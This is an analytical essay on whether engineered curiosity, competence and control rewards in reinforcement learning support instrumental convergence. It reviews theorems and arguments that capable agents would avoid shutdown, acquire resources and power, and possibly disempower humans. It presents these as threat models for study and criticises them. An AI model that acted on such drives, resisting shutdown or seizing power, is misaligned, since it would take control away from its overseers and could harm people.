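# Do engineered rewards for curiosity, competence and control support instrumental convergence?

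## Rewards, exploration and instrumental goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Designers usually reward success at a task, such as winning a game or getting out of a maze. For more than twenty years, some of them have also rewarded programs for encountering something new, mastering a skill or keeping control over their surroundings. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have argued for instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different agents would pursue a few of the same intermediate aims, such as gaining information and resources, because those aims serve so many different ends. The rewards for novelty, skill and control resemble these aims, and some writers treat them as evidence for the thesis.

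### Learning by trial and error

In a hypothetical example, a robot starts in the first of twenty rooms in a row. Each room has a red door and a blue door. One leads to the next room and the other to the street, which ends the attempt and sends the robot back to the first room. The correct colour varies from room to room but stays the same across attempts. A prize is behind the correct door of the twentieth room.

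Researchers call the robot the *agent*, the room it stands in the *state*, and going through a door an *action*. Each attempt is an *episode*. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, here 1 for the prize and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Learning adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

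More precisely, the agent should maximise its *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, write the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Under a perfect policy, the robot wins the prize at its twentieth choice, nineteen steps after its first, so the return is γ¹⁹. That is about 0.83 if γ is 0.99 but only about 0.14 if γ is 0.9, so an agent with a lower discount factor gives less weight to distant rewards.

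An agent that starts out ignorant must also decide how much to repeat actions that have already brought rewards and how much to try others that might bring better ones. RiverSwim, a standard test problem, illustrates this conflict clearly. In the version that *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses, the river has six positions. Moving left at the near end gives a reward of 5 each time, or 1,000 over an episode of 200 steps. Swimming against the current to the far end gives a reward of 10,000 each time, but the agent gets no reward along the way to indicate that the effort is worthwhile.

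### Why random trial fails when reward is rare

The twenty rooms are an example of *sparse reward*, where task reward is so rare that random behaviour almost never earns it. Until the robot first finds the prize, every action earns zero, so it has no basis for preferring one door to another and can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, so the robot needs about a million attempts on average to find the prize once. An attempt lasts only two doors on average, but at ten seconds a door, finding the prize would still take about eight months of continuous trying. With thirty rooms, it would take nearly 700 years.

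*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) analyzes a problem of this kind, a chain of states in which one wrong action ends the episode. It derives the same exponential growth and argues that the chain is representative of sparse-reward problems generally. The "deep sea" problem in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) is a grid of N by N cells where only N correct moves in a row lead to a treasure chest. Random play takes an average of 2ᴺ episodes to reach it, which for N = 50 is about 1.1 quadrillion (the paper's "quintillion" is a slip). *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of small diagnostic tests, tried several standard agents on deep sea, and only Bootstrapped DQN, an algorithm designed for efficient exploration, scored well. Among actual games, the usual example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, where, according to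 Aubret and colleagues, the player earns reward only for finding an object or reaching the exit of a room.

A robot that explores deliberately can solve the twenty-room puzzle fairly quickly. If it remembers which doors led to the street and heads each time for the first door it has not yet tried, it will fail about ten times and collect the prize on about the eleventh attempt. For the deep-sea grid, *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* gives an expected learning time of (N+1)/2 episodes when the agent explores this way. Coin-tossing is so much slower because it does not direct the robot towards doors it has not tried.

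### Rewards for something other than the task

One remedy is for the designer to add a *shaping term*, an extra reward that guides the agent towards the task, such as 0.1 for each room it advances. But Aubret and colleagues point out that a good step-by-step reward for navigation requires the shortest path to the goal, which is what the agent was supposed to find. Shaping terms also tend to contain errors that the designer discovers only when the agent exploits them.

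A different remedy needs no map. The designer can reward the robot for entering any room it has not entered before, wherever that room may lead. This is an *exploration bonus*, and it belongs to the wider class of *intrinsic rewards*, which are rewards for something other than task success. The *task reward* is the signal that scores success at what the designer wants done, and many authors call it extrinsic reward. (Bonuses are not the only cure. The method in the deep-sea paper works by randomising the agent's estimates of how much reward lies ahead.)

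The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation comes from psychology. In an example from Aubret and colleagues, a student who does his mathematics homework because he finds it interesting is intrinsically motivated, while a classmate who does it for the grade is extrinsically motivated. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) applied the distinction to machines, using a simulated playroom. The room contained a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that cried out only if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was playing. Making the monkey cry out from scratch took fourteen actions in the right order. The agent received intrinsic reward whenever a light or sound changed in a way it had failed to predict. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank and the agent moved on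 to something else. Along the way it learned skills, such as working the light switch, that made the long sequence much easier to put together.

Intrinsic rewards come in three broad families. An agent receives curiosity rewards for encountering things that are new to it or learning to predict them, competence rewards for getting better at bringing about effects at will, and control rewards for being in situations where its actions can make a large difference to what happens next. The best-known measure of control is *empowerment*, the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its later observations. Designers of intrinsic rewards often hope they will work across many tasks. For example, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* proposes empowerment as a "rather universal" function to replace utility functions that someone has to design and adjust for each case.

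### Final goals and instrumental subgoals

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental subgoal* is something it pursues because it expects it to serve another goal. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of aeroplane passengers. Nearly all of them bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere, and it would be odd to conclude that they have a drive to buy tickets. The article uses this example to show that an agent can pursue a subgoal without a separate motive for it, and will drop the subgoal when it no longer serves the agent's goal.

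A reward is a signal that shapes an agent's behaviour during training. It is distinct from a goal, whether final or instrumental, and does not settle what the trained agent will pursue or why. Intrinsic rewards are also an awkward fit with instrumental convergence, which concerns things that agents seek as means, because an intrinsic reward is given for those things whether or not they serve a task.

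The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the thesis its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He began with a robot whose only goal is to play chess, but which resists being switched off. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would model their own operation and improve themselves. They would clarify their goals, express them as a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) and come close to rational economic behaviour. They would protect that function from modification, their measures of success from corruption, and themselves from harm. They would also acquire resources and use them efficiently.

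In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) argues that a chess-playing robot that improves the rate at which it learns will perform better from then on, and that it can't play chess if it is switched off. He also argues that space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, and that the robot has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement, adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors.

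The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into an explicit thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that several things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He put them in five categories:

- Self-preservation. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
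- Goal-content integrity. It is also more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, and for similar reasons agents will value many kinds of information.
- Technological perfection. Better technology yields more of whatever the agent values from the same inputs.
- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any project.

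Bostrom's formulation moves from the *usefulness claim*, that these subgoals help with most goals, to the *pursuit claim*, that capable agents will therefore pursue them. The pursuit claim needs more support, because a useful option may not be the best one available. In another of the LessWrong article's examples, buying a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco gets a traveller closer to their goal than doing nothing, but a sensible traveller buys the $400 ticket. Bostrom's conclusion goes further. A superintelligent agent whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats to itself. The *conflict claim* is that agents will pursue these subgoals far enough to harm people, and someone could reject it while accepting the other two claims.

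Of everything on the two lists, information is the closest to the engineers' curiosity rewards. In formal models, the *value of information* is how much better an agent can expect to do by deciding well with the information than by deciding well without it. Learning the correct colour of every door before its first attempt raises the robot's expected reward for that attempt from about one in a million to 1. Most of that knowledge would still be useful if the prize were moved to the twelfth room, which is a small example of instrumental convergence. The colour of the wallpaper has no value to the robot because it changes no decision. Bostrom also accepts that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own knowledge, and that an agent may prefer to have less knowledge where knowledge uses up resources. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable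 rock, attaches itself there permanently and digests part of its own brain.

The engineers' rewards only partly match the philosophers' lists of instrumental goals. Rewarding competence is clearly related to self-improvement, and rewarding control to acquiring resources, but none of the three families of rewards corresponds to protecting one's goals from change. Some items on the lists are also in doubt. Lawfare's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI system's incentives to improve itself are more complicated than the classic accounts assume.

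### What is in dispute

Designers working on different problems have repeatedly arrived at rewards for information, skill and control. According to the *rediscovery argument*, if they did so independently, a natural explanation is that these things help with almost any goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* comes close to stating this argument, and says the 2005 work on empowerment had already recognised the principle in Omohundro's paper.

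According to the *sample-efficiency reply*, these rewards only help a learner find sparse reward in fewer trials. A bonus that brings the robot to the prize on its eleventh attempt instead of its millionth is useful, but its success is evidence about how to train the robot and doesn't settle what the robot would pursue once it knew the doors.

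## The argument from rediscovery, premise by premise

The rediscovery argument has four premises:

1. The engineered rewards target the same things as the convergent subgoals.
2. Designers arrived at these rewards independently.
3. The best explanation for this is that information, competence and control help with most tasks.
4. What helps a learner in training is also what a capable goal-directed agent would pursue.

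If all four hold, capable agents with very different final goals would pursue information, competence and control.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, similarly infer that edge detectors are useful for a range of tasks because image-recognition networks reliably learn to detect edges. But those networks learned this through training. People chose to reward curiosity, so the designers' agreement may partly reflect what they already believed.

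### Who has made the argument

Jacob Cannell comes closest to making this argument in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He holds that nearly all final goals make empowerment worth pursuing, and he lists simulated agents whose only reward was some approximation of it. They moved to the centres of mazes, used keys, escaped predators, opened doors, and learned to run and hop. He treats curiosity as a subgoal of empowerment, since an agent that predicts the world better can steer it better. He also claims that experiments already show plans for different goals converging fairly quickly, and so infers instrumental convergence from engineered rewards.

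The experiments are weaker evidence than Cannell suggests. He admits that the simulated worlds are simple and that the agents often start with a model of how their world works. More importantly, an agent that goes to the centre of a maze because its designer rewards empowerment only shows where that reward leads. To support instrumental convergence, the experiments would need to show that agents with other goals go there too.

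Most of Cannell's reasoning also runs in the opposite direction, from instrumental convergence, which he calls intuitively obvious, to the conclusion that empowerment is a good thing to build into machines. He proposes AI systems that empower humans, so that the systems need no detailed model of human values. Researchers at Oxford and DeepMind, whose experiments he describes, reasoned the same way. They rewarded an artificial assistant for widening another agent's choices, and cited theoretical work on instrumental convergence to justify this.

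So the four-premise argument is largely a reconstruction. Cannell asserts something like the first premise and assumes something like the fourth, but he doesn't argue that designers worked independently, or that the usefulness of these things best explains their agreement. He comes closest to arguing for independence when he remarks that the 2005 work on empowerment anticipated Omohundro.

The 2005 passage he quotes supports both sides. It observes that sugar gives a bacterium more places to go, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. The paper then looks for a way to measure what these have in common. It started with the philosophers' idea and arrived at the reward afterwards, so the choice of reward doesn't test the idea, although the results of using it might. The same passage also recommends a measure that gives an animal immediate feedback,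 without a long history of experience, and suggests that this could speed up evolution, which is close to the sample-efficiency reply.

Cannell explains human motives in a similar way. He puts reproduction about 32 years after birth, or roughly 10¹¹ cycles of the brain's fastest synchronised rhythm. He argues that this is much too far ahead for a brain to plan for explicitly, so evolution gave people a desire for empowerment as a substitute. If he is right, control is useful for reproduction, but people want it for its own sake because they can't do the planning. It wouldn't follow that a better planner would also want it for its own sake.

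### How far the argument could reach

The first premise is only partly true, because the engineered rewards can conflict. Cannell notes that an agent that maximises empowerment generally makes its surroundings more predictable, while many curiosity rewards increase when the agent is surprised. He reconciles the two by saying that intelligent agents first seek surprise, then seek control, and finally use what they have gained, but a fixed reward for surprise does not produce that sequence by design.

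In the third premise, "help with most tasks" is ambiguous. It could mean that having information or control helps an agent succeed, or that rewarding an agent for gaining them helps it learn. A bonus for entering new rooms would help the robot from the twenty-room example learn wherever the prize was, but once the robot knows the doors, a room it has never visited is of no use. Designers also tend to add bonuses when ordinary training fails, so the tasks where they have found bonuses useful are not a fair sample of tasks in general.

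Even if the first three premises are true, they support only the usefulness claim. The pursuit claim also requires the fourth. None of the premises is about other people, so the argument can't establish the conflict claim, which is about harm to them.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three similar claims, which he calls Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The last is stronger than the conflict claim because it requires agents to pursue something to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He illustrates the differences with money, which would serve many of his goals. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people seek some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and very few try to take over the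 world.

There are direct mathematical arguments for versions of the usefulness claim, so it doesn't depend on what designers did. The rediscovery argument is worth making only if it adds something to those arguments.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

The best-known result of this kind comes from Turner and colleagues. They take an environment with fixed rules, consider all the reward functions an agent could have in it, and ask how many of them make a given action optimal.

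Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, where the agent stays forever. The right branch leads to a junction that connects to three other such end states. Each state has a reward drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is close to 1, so only the end state's reward matters much. The best policy is to head for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal for three quarters of reward functions.

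The agent can also expect to do better on the right. The expected maximum of *n* such draws is *n*/(*n*+1), which is 1/2 for the single end state on the left and 3/4 for the best of the three on the right. Turner and colleagues call this kind of average POWER. It measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over reward functions, excluding the reward for its current state and adjusting for the discount factor.

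A later version of the proof doesn't require independent draws. Suppose the left end state is worth 0.9 and the other three are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, so that the agent should go left. There are 24 ways to distribute these four numbers among the four end states. The 0.9 is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18, so three quarters of the rearrangements favour going right. In general, if one action offers all the options of another under different labels, and perhaps more besides, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour it as favour the other. (The theorem has further conditions, for example about whether the agent can reach the same states by another route.)

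The share of reward functions that favour going right depends on the discount factor. If it is close to 0, the agent cares only about the next state. The left end state and the right-hand junction are then equally likely to have the higher reward, so the share is only half. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal explanation of the result, gives an example from noughts and crosses in which the agent cares a lot about the future. One move keeps five final positions open and is best for half of all goals, while each move that ends the game immediately is best for only a tenth.

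If the agent can't leave shutdown, shutdown is like the left branch. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their average reward over time tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. They also apply the theorem to Pac-Man, where death leads to one "game over" screen and staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual score.

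But having more options isn't always better. Someone who has to travel to a random point on Earth should probably start by driving to the airport, but not if they own a private jet that can take off from anywhere. Turner and colleagues also give an example where seeking POWER is a detour. Going north keeps three end states within reach, while going north-east keeps only two of those three. North has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but north-east is better for two thirds of goals. A designer who rewarded the agent for keeping as many end states as possible within reach would therefore teach it the wrong move for most tasks here.

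POWER also differs from empowerment, the usual basis for control rewards. Suppose an agent chooses one of two rooms, then ends up in one of two gardens. In one version its choice of room also determines the garden, and in the other it can choose the garden separately. It can reach two places at each step in both versions, so its empowerment is the same. But the second version gives it more control over the whole route, and POWER reflects this. So even if the theorem shows that POWER is useful, that doesn't mean engineers are rewarding the same thing.

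The theorem also doesn't support the argument for curiosity, because it concerns optimal policies in environments where the agent can see everything relevant and already acts as though it knows all the rules. Such an agent has nothing to learn, so it gains nothing from information, although information is the convergent subgoal that engineered rewards match best.

### Information and other forms of power

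In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a more general argument that does cover information. He considers an agent that makes a series of choices and maximises the expected value of the final outcome. Its preferences are drawn at random by a method that favours no outcome over another, rules out no set of preferences, and almost never leaves the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

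Tarsney defines power by the outcomes and probabilities of outcomes that an agent can bring about. In the simplest case, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can do everything it could do from the other position, and something else as well. He proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as a general-purpose resource such as money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

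Free information can't reduce an agent's power in this sense, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. A robot that knew the colours of all twenty doors could still choose between them at random. Tarsney notes the close connection with Good's theorem, a 1966 result that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Without help, however, the robot's knowledge isn't free. It takes about ten failed attempts to acquire, and neither result implies that every discovery is worth the effort.

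Tarsney argues that survival usually gives an agent more power than death, since a surviving agent could still choose to do nothing. But he thinks real options are rarely so easy to rank, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will prefer.

His counterexample is easiest to follow with four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. If the agent considers three outcomes perfect and one worthless, it prefers the first situation, because the second leaves a one-in-six chance of the worthless outcome. If it considers only one outcome good, it prefers the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance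 of that outcome instead of one in three. So we need to know something about the agent's goals to tell which situation gives it more of the power it would want.

So a version of the usefulness claim has good support, for information as well as control, and this support doesn't depend on what designers did. Tarsney says only that the thesis contains a "non-trivial grain of truth". He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

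### From usefulness to pursuit

The weak point of these results is the step from most possible goals to the goals that real agents will have. Thorstad makes this objection to the theorem about keeping options open. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

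The same trick works at the fork. If someone divides the single end state on the left into four almost identical ones, there are now seven end states, and going left is best for four sevenths of reward functions instead of a quarter, though nothing important about the world has changed. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem have to either accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless, or say that a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

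I think the second answer is clearly better, but it has a cost.

An argument that counts end states therefore needs a reason to think their rewards vary independently, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

Thorstad also denies that an agent's behaviour depends on what it would do if its values were rearranged. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he refrains from robbing her by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him any more likely to harm her either. He thinks the important question is how an agent acquires its values, and argues that an AI system with decent training data and some capacity for moral learning could reliably come to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity.

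His evidence that AI systems can learn such values is weaker. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that it understood the moral problem, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it would do if it had the opportunity.

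In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He complained that it gives a very unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning. The theorem assumes that an agent maximises its reward function perfectly, whereas a trained agent may have other aims or none.

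This is also a problem for the fourth premise of the rediscovery argument, which moves directly from what helps in training to what the trained agent would pursue. A curiosity bonus can help an agent learn a game whether the trained agent then seeks novelty for its own sake, seeks information only when it helps to win, or repeats the moves that won.

Some of the restrictions can be relaxed. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* considers decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn by interacting with their environment. Turner and colleagues had already pointed out that optimal policies can be misleading about power. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that anyone who can choose a ticket has the power to win the lottery. In another of their examples, one branch leads to more end states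 than the other, but two of those states can each be reached only by one action among an astronomically large number. A learner would almost certainly never find those actions, so the other branch gives it more power in practice.

The rediscovery argument could add evidence that the theorems don't provide. The theorems cover every assignment of rewards, including a vast number that nobody would use, while designers train agents that have to learn, on tasks that somebody cares about. If information and control proved useful across a wide range of such tasks, that would be evidence about the goals people actually give to machines. But it would still be evidence only that information and control are useful. Supporting the pursuit claim would require agents that came to seek them without being rewarded for it.

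### From pursuit to conflict

The claim about conflict needs still more support. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when the discount factor is close to 1. They say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They also cite earlier experiments in which agents that minimised a human player's empowerment were hostile, while agents that maximised it were helpful. In those experiments, the effect of the reward depended on whose control it measured and whether the agent was rewarded for increasing or reducing that control.

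Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown is the wrong thing to prove. An agent's tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop it if it was already trying to disempower them, but not why it was trying to. Disempowering people also isn't an obvious way to keep options open. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that it might close some off, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

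Whether one agent's power comes at the expense of another's depends partly on what they want. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza without having taken it from anyone. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, each could get their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it.

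Tarsney thinks an agent's opportunities also matter. Most goals would give an agent reason to pursue a good chance of gaining the ability to bring about almost any outcome, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up a lot to try. He expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world with many powerful agents, where bids for power are risky and rule out things like a quiet private life.

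## What curiosity, competence and control rewards measure

The rediscovery argument begins with the claim that engineered rewards target the same things as the convergent subgoals. Testing this claim means looking at how designers calculate the rewards, because a learning agent responds to the resulting number. Names like "curiosity" and "control" make the claim sound obvious without this check.

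Intrinsic rewards aren't tied to any particular task. Aubret and colleagues adopt a definition in which these rewards come from comparing pieces of information with each other, regardless of what the information means. Instrumental convergence isn't specific to one goal either, since it is the claim that certain things help with most goals. So a reward can match a convergent subgoal even if it is useless for some tasks. The match depends on whether the agent gets more reward for things that help with more goals.

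### Curiosity

The simplest curiosity reward is a *count bonus*, which is larger for states the agent has seldom visited. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, use this version:

novelty(s) = −log₂ [N(s) / N]

Here s is a state, N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all states. After 100 total visits, a state visited 50 times gives a bonus of 1 bit, and a state visited once gives about 6.6 bits. The bonus depends only on the number of visits, not on what the agent learned from them. A library visited 50 times gives a smaller bonus than an empty cupboard opened once, even if the library still contains far more that the agent could use.

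Another option is to reward *prediction error*, so that the agent earns more when it is wrong about what happens next. For example, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, write the reward from the simulated playroom with the toy monkey roughly as follows:

reward ∝ 1 − P(s′ | s) if s′ is a salient event, and 0 otherwise

The state before the event is s, the state after it is s′, and P(s′ | s) is approximately the probability that the agent's model gave to going from one to the other in a single step. If the model gave a light a 0.9 chance of coming on, the agent earns an amount proportional to 0.1 when it does. (For camera images, designers often use the squared distance between the predicted image and the actual one.)

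The playroom's designers decided by hand which events counted as salient, such as a light coming on or a bell ringing. That list reflects a judgement about what was worth learning, so the agent's success is partly due to the list as well as the reward. Prediction error also rewards an agent for watching things it can never learn to predict. If coin tosses counted as salient, an agent watching a fair coin would earn 1/2 on every toss forever, a simple case of what researchers call the "noisy TV problem".

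*Information gain* avoids this problem in principle, because it measures how much an observation changes the agent's model:

information gain(s, a) = the average over outcomes s′ of KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

In this formula, p_old is the agent's current prediction of what action a will do in state s, and p_new is the prediction it would make after seeing the outcome s′. The average weights each outcome by its probability under p_old. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of p_new(x) × log₂ [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] over all outcomes x, and is zero when the two predictions are the same.

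Suppose the robot from the twenty-room example is in a room where it has never tried either door. It gives the red door a probability of 1/2 of leading to the next room and 1/2 of leading to the street. Once it has gone through, it will be certain where the door leads, so the information gain is log₂ (1 ÷ 1/2), or 1 bit. Going through the same door again gives it no more information. An agent that already knows a coin is fair also gains no information from another toss, because its prediction for the next toss stays the same.

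In practice, an agent may take a long time to learn that something is random. Mantiuk and colleagues tested several rewards in a small grid world with walls, patches of ice where the agent slid unpredictably, and lava that ended the episode. Each agent had five runs of 10,000 steps. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but it kept trying to predict the ice and often slid into the lava. This shows that a reward for information need not account for the danger of gathering it, but it is weak evidence about how an agent with only one life would behave, because a death ended the episode and not the run.

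More importantly, information gain, unlike the convergent subgoal, doesn't depend on whether the information is useful. Suppose the robot's room also has a curtain hiding wallpaper that is equally likely to be any of four colours. Looking behind the curtain gains the robot 2 bits, twice as much as trying the door, but only the door can get it closer to the prize.

The reward still matches the subgoal fairly well. Both are about what the agent knows, and an agent that doesn't know what it will have to do later has a reason to learn widely. But the reward is the same for a bit of information about wallpaper as for a bit about doors, whereas an agent with a goal would not value them equally.

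### Competence

Self-determination theory, an influential psychological theory of motivation, treats competence as a single need, but an analysis of the theory's texts found four meanings of the word: seeing that one's actions have effects, using a skill, performing well at a task, and becoming more capable. Starting from that analysis, Lintunen and colleagues looked for existing reward formulas to fit each meaning.

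A method called RIDE rewards an agent for having an effect. It measures how much a learned summary of the scene changes from one state to the next, then divides that by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited the new state. The summary is meant to leave out anything the agent can't affect. But the reward doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so an agent can get as much for breaking a machine as for repairing it, if the two changes are equally large and it has visited the resulting states equally often.

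A reward for *success at self-set goals* is closer to the everyday meaning of competence. In a system called RIG, the agent generates its own goals and earns more as it gets closer to them:

reward = −‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖_A

Here g is the goal, s′ is the state the agent has just reached, and φ is a learned function that turns an observation into a short list of numbers. The bars are the distance between the two lists, and A is a table of weights that makes some numbers count more than others. The reward is negative until the agent reaches the goal, then zero. A simpler version gives the agent 1 for success and 0 for failure.

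An agent that could choose its own goals freely might do best under such a reward by choosing something trivial, such as staying where it is. So designers also need a rule for choosing goals. One such rule uses *learning progress*, the rate at which the agent's performance is changing. Lintunen and colleagues describe a system called CURIOUS, in which a simulated robot arm learns to move cubes. Its designers sorted the possible goals into groups, and the arm chooses group i with probability

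p(i) = ε/n + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| / (the sum of |LP| over all groups)

LP(i) is the change over time in the arm's recent success rate at goals in group i, n is the number of groups, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that guarantees every group some practice.

Suppose there are four groups and ε is 0.2. The arm's success rate has stayed at 95% for pushing a nearby cube, risen from 20% to 50% for stacking cubes, fallen from 60% to 50% for lifting, and stayed at zero for a cube that is out of reach. The arm will then choose stacking 65% of the time, lifting 25% of the time, and each of the other two 5% of the time. It returns to skills it is losing, such as lifting, because the formula ignores the sign of the change. It mostly avoids goals that are too easy or impossible.

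CURIOUS uses learning progress only to select goals, but designers can also use it as a reward. If they count a decline as negative, the agent's total reward for a skill equals its overall improvement at that skill. Raising its success rate from 20% to 90% at stacking cubes gives a total reward of 0.7, and so does the same improvement at balancing them on their corners, even if nobody has any use for the second skill.

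The corresponding convergent subgoal is self-improvement, or what Bostrom calls cognitive enhancement. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot has levelled off at winning 60% of its games, while its juggling has improved from 10% to 40%. A reward for learning progress would favour juggling. It would also give the robot nothing for staying at 99% in chess, although a robot whose goal was to win would have good reason to stay there. Omohundro was also describing systems that modify themselves, while these formulas only reward practice.

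Learning progress could be a better match for general improvement if the set of tasks were broad. An agent that found a better way to reason might improve at most of its tasks at once, and would earn more for that than for learning to juggle. But this depends on which tasks the designers include, and CURIOUS uses groups of goals defined by hand. Learning progress therefore measures improvement at the chosen tasks well, but only loosely measures the kind of improvement that would help with most goals.

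### Control

In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. They think such judgements reflect a general preference for being prepared, and they present empowerment as a way to measure preparedness:

empowerment(s) = the maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the agent's action in state s, S′ is what it observes afterwards, and p(a) is the probability that it chooses action a. I is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation. Its maximum over p(a) is the *channel capacity*, the engineering term for the most information a communication line can reliably carry. Here the action is the message sent and the observation is the message received. Because the formula takes this maximum, empowerment depends on what the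 agent could do, not on what it actually does.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and observes only its own position. Moving into a wall has the same result as staying put.

| Position | Different results | One-step empowerment |
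|---|---|---|
| Open cell | 5 | log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2 bits |
| Corridor or corner | 3 | about 1.6 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | 1 bit |
| Walls on all sides | 1 | 0 bits |

Randomness lowers empowerment. On a patch of ice where all five actions have the same chance of sending the agent to each neighbouring cell, its position afterwards carries no information about which action it took, so its empowerment is zero even though it could end up in several places.

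Looking only one step ahead can be misleading because the middle of a small room scores the same as the middle of a field, so researchers often use sequences of actions. In a 10 by 10 maze that Salge and colleagues describe, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent can reach 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. Cells with high empowerment also tend to be closer, on average, to the other cells. This is good evidence for a link with instrumental convergence, because an agent that didn't yet know where it would have to go would do well to wait in one of these cells. But Salge and colleagues say that no one knows how generally the relationship holds. It fails, for example, when something important lies just beyond the number of steps the agent considers.

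The number of action sequences also grows quickly with their length. Five actions allow 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten. Larger systems therefore use approximations, some of which make control hard to separate from competence. In Variational Intrinsic Control, which Lintunen and colleagues discuss as a competence reward, the agent picks a skill and carries it out, and a learned model predicts which skill it used from the starting and final states. The reward is log₂ q − log₂ p, where q is the probability the model assigns to the skill the agent used and p is the probability with which the agent picked it. If the agent picks among eight skills uniformly at random and the model always predicts the right one with certainty, the reward is 3 bits. If the model can only narrow the choice to two equally likely skills, the reward is 2 bits.

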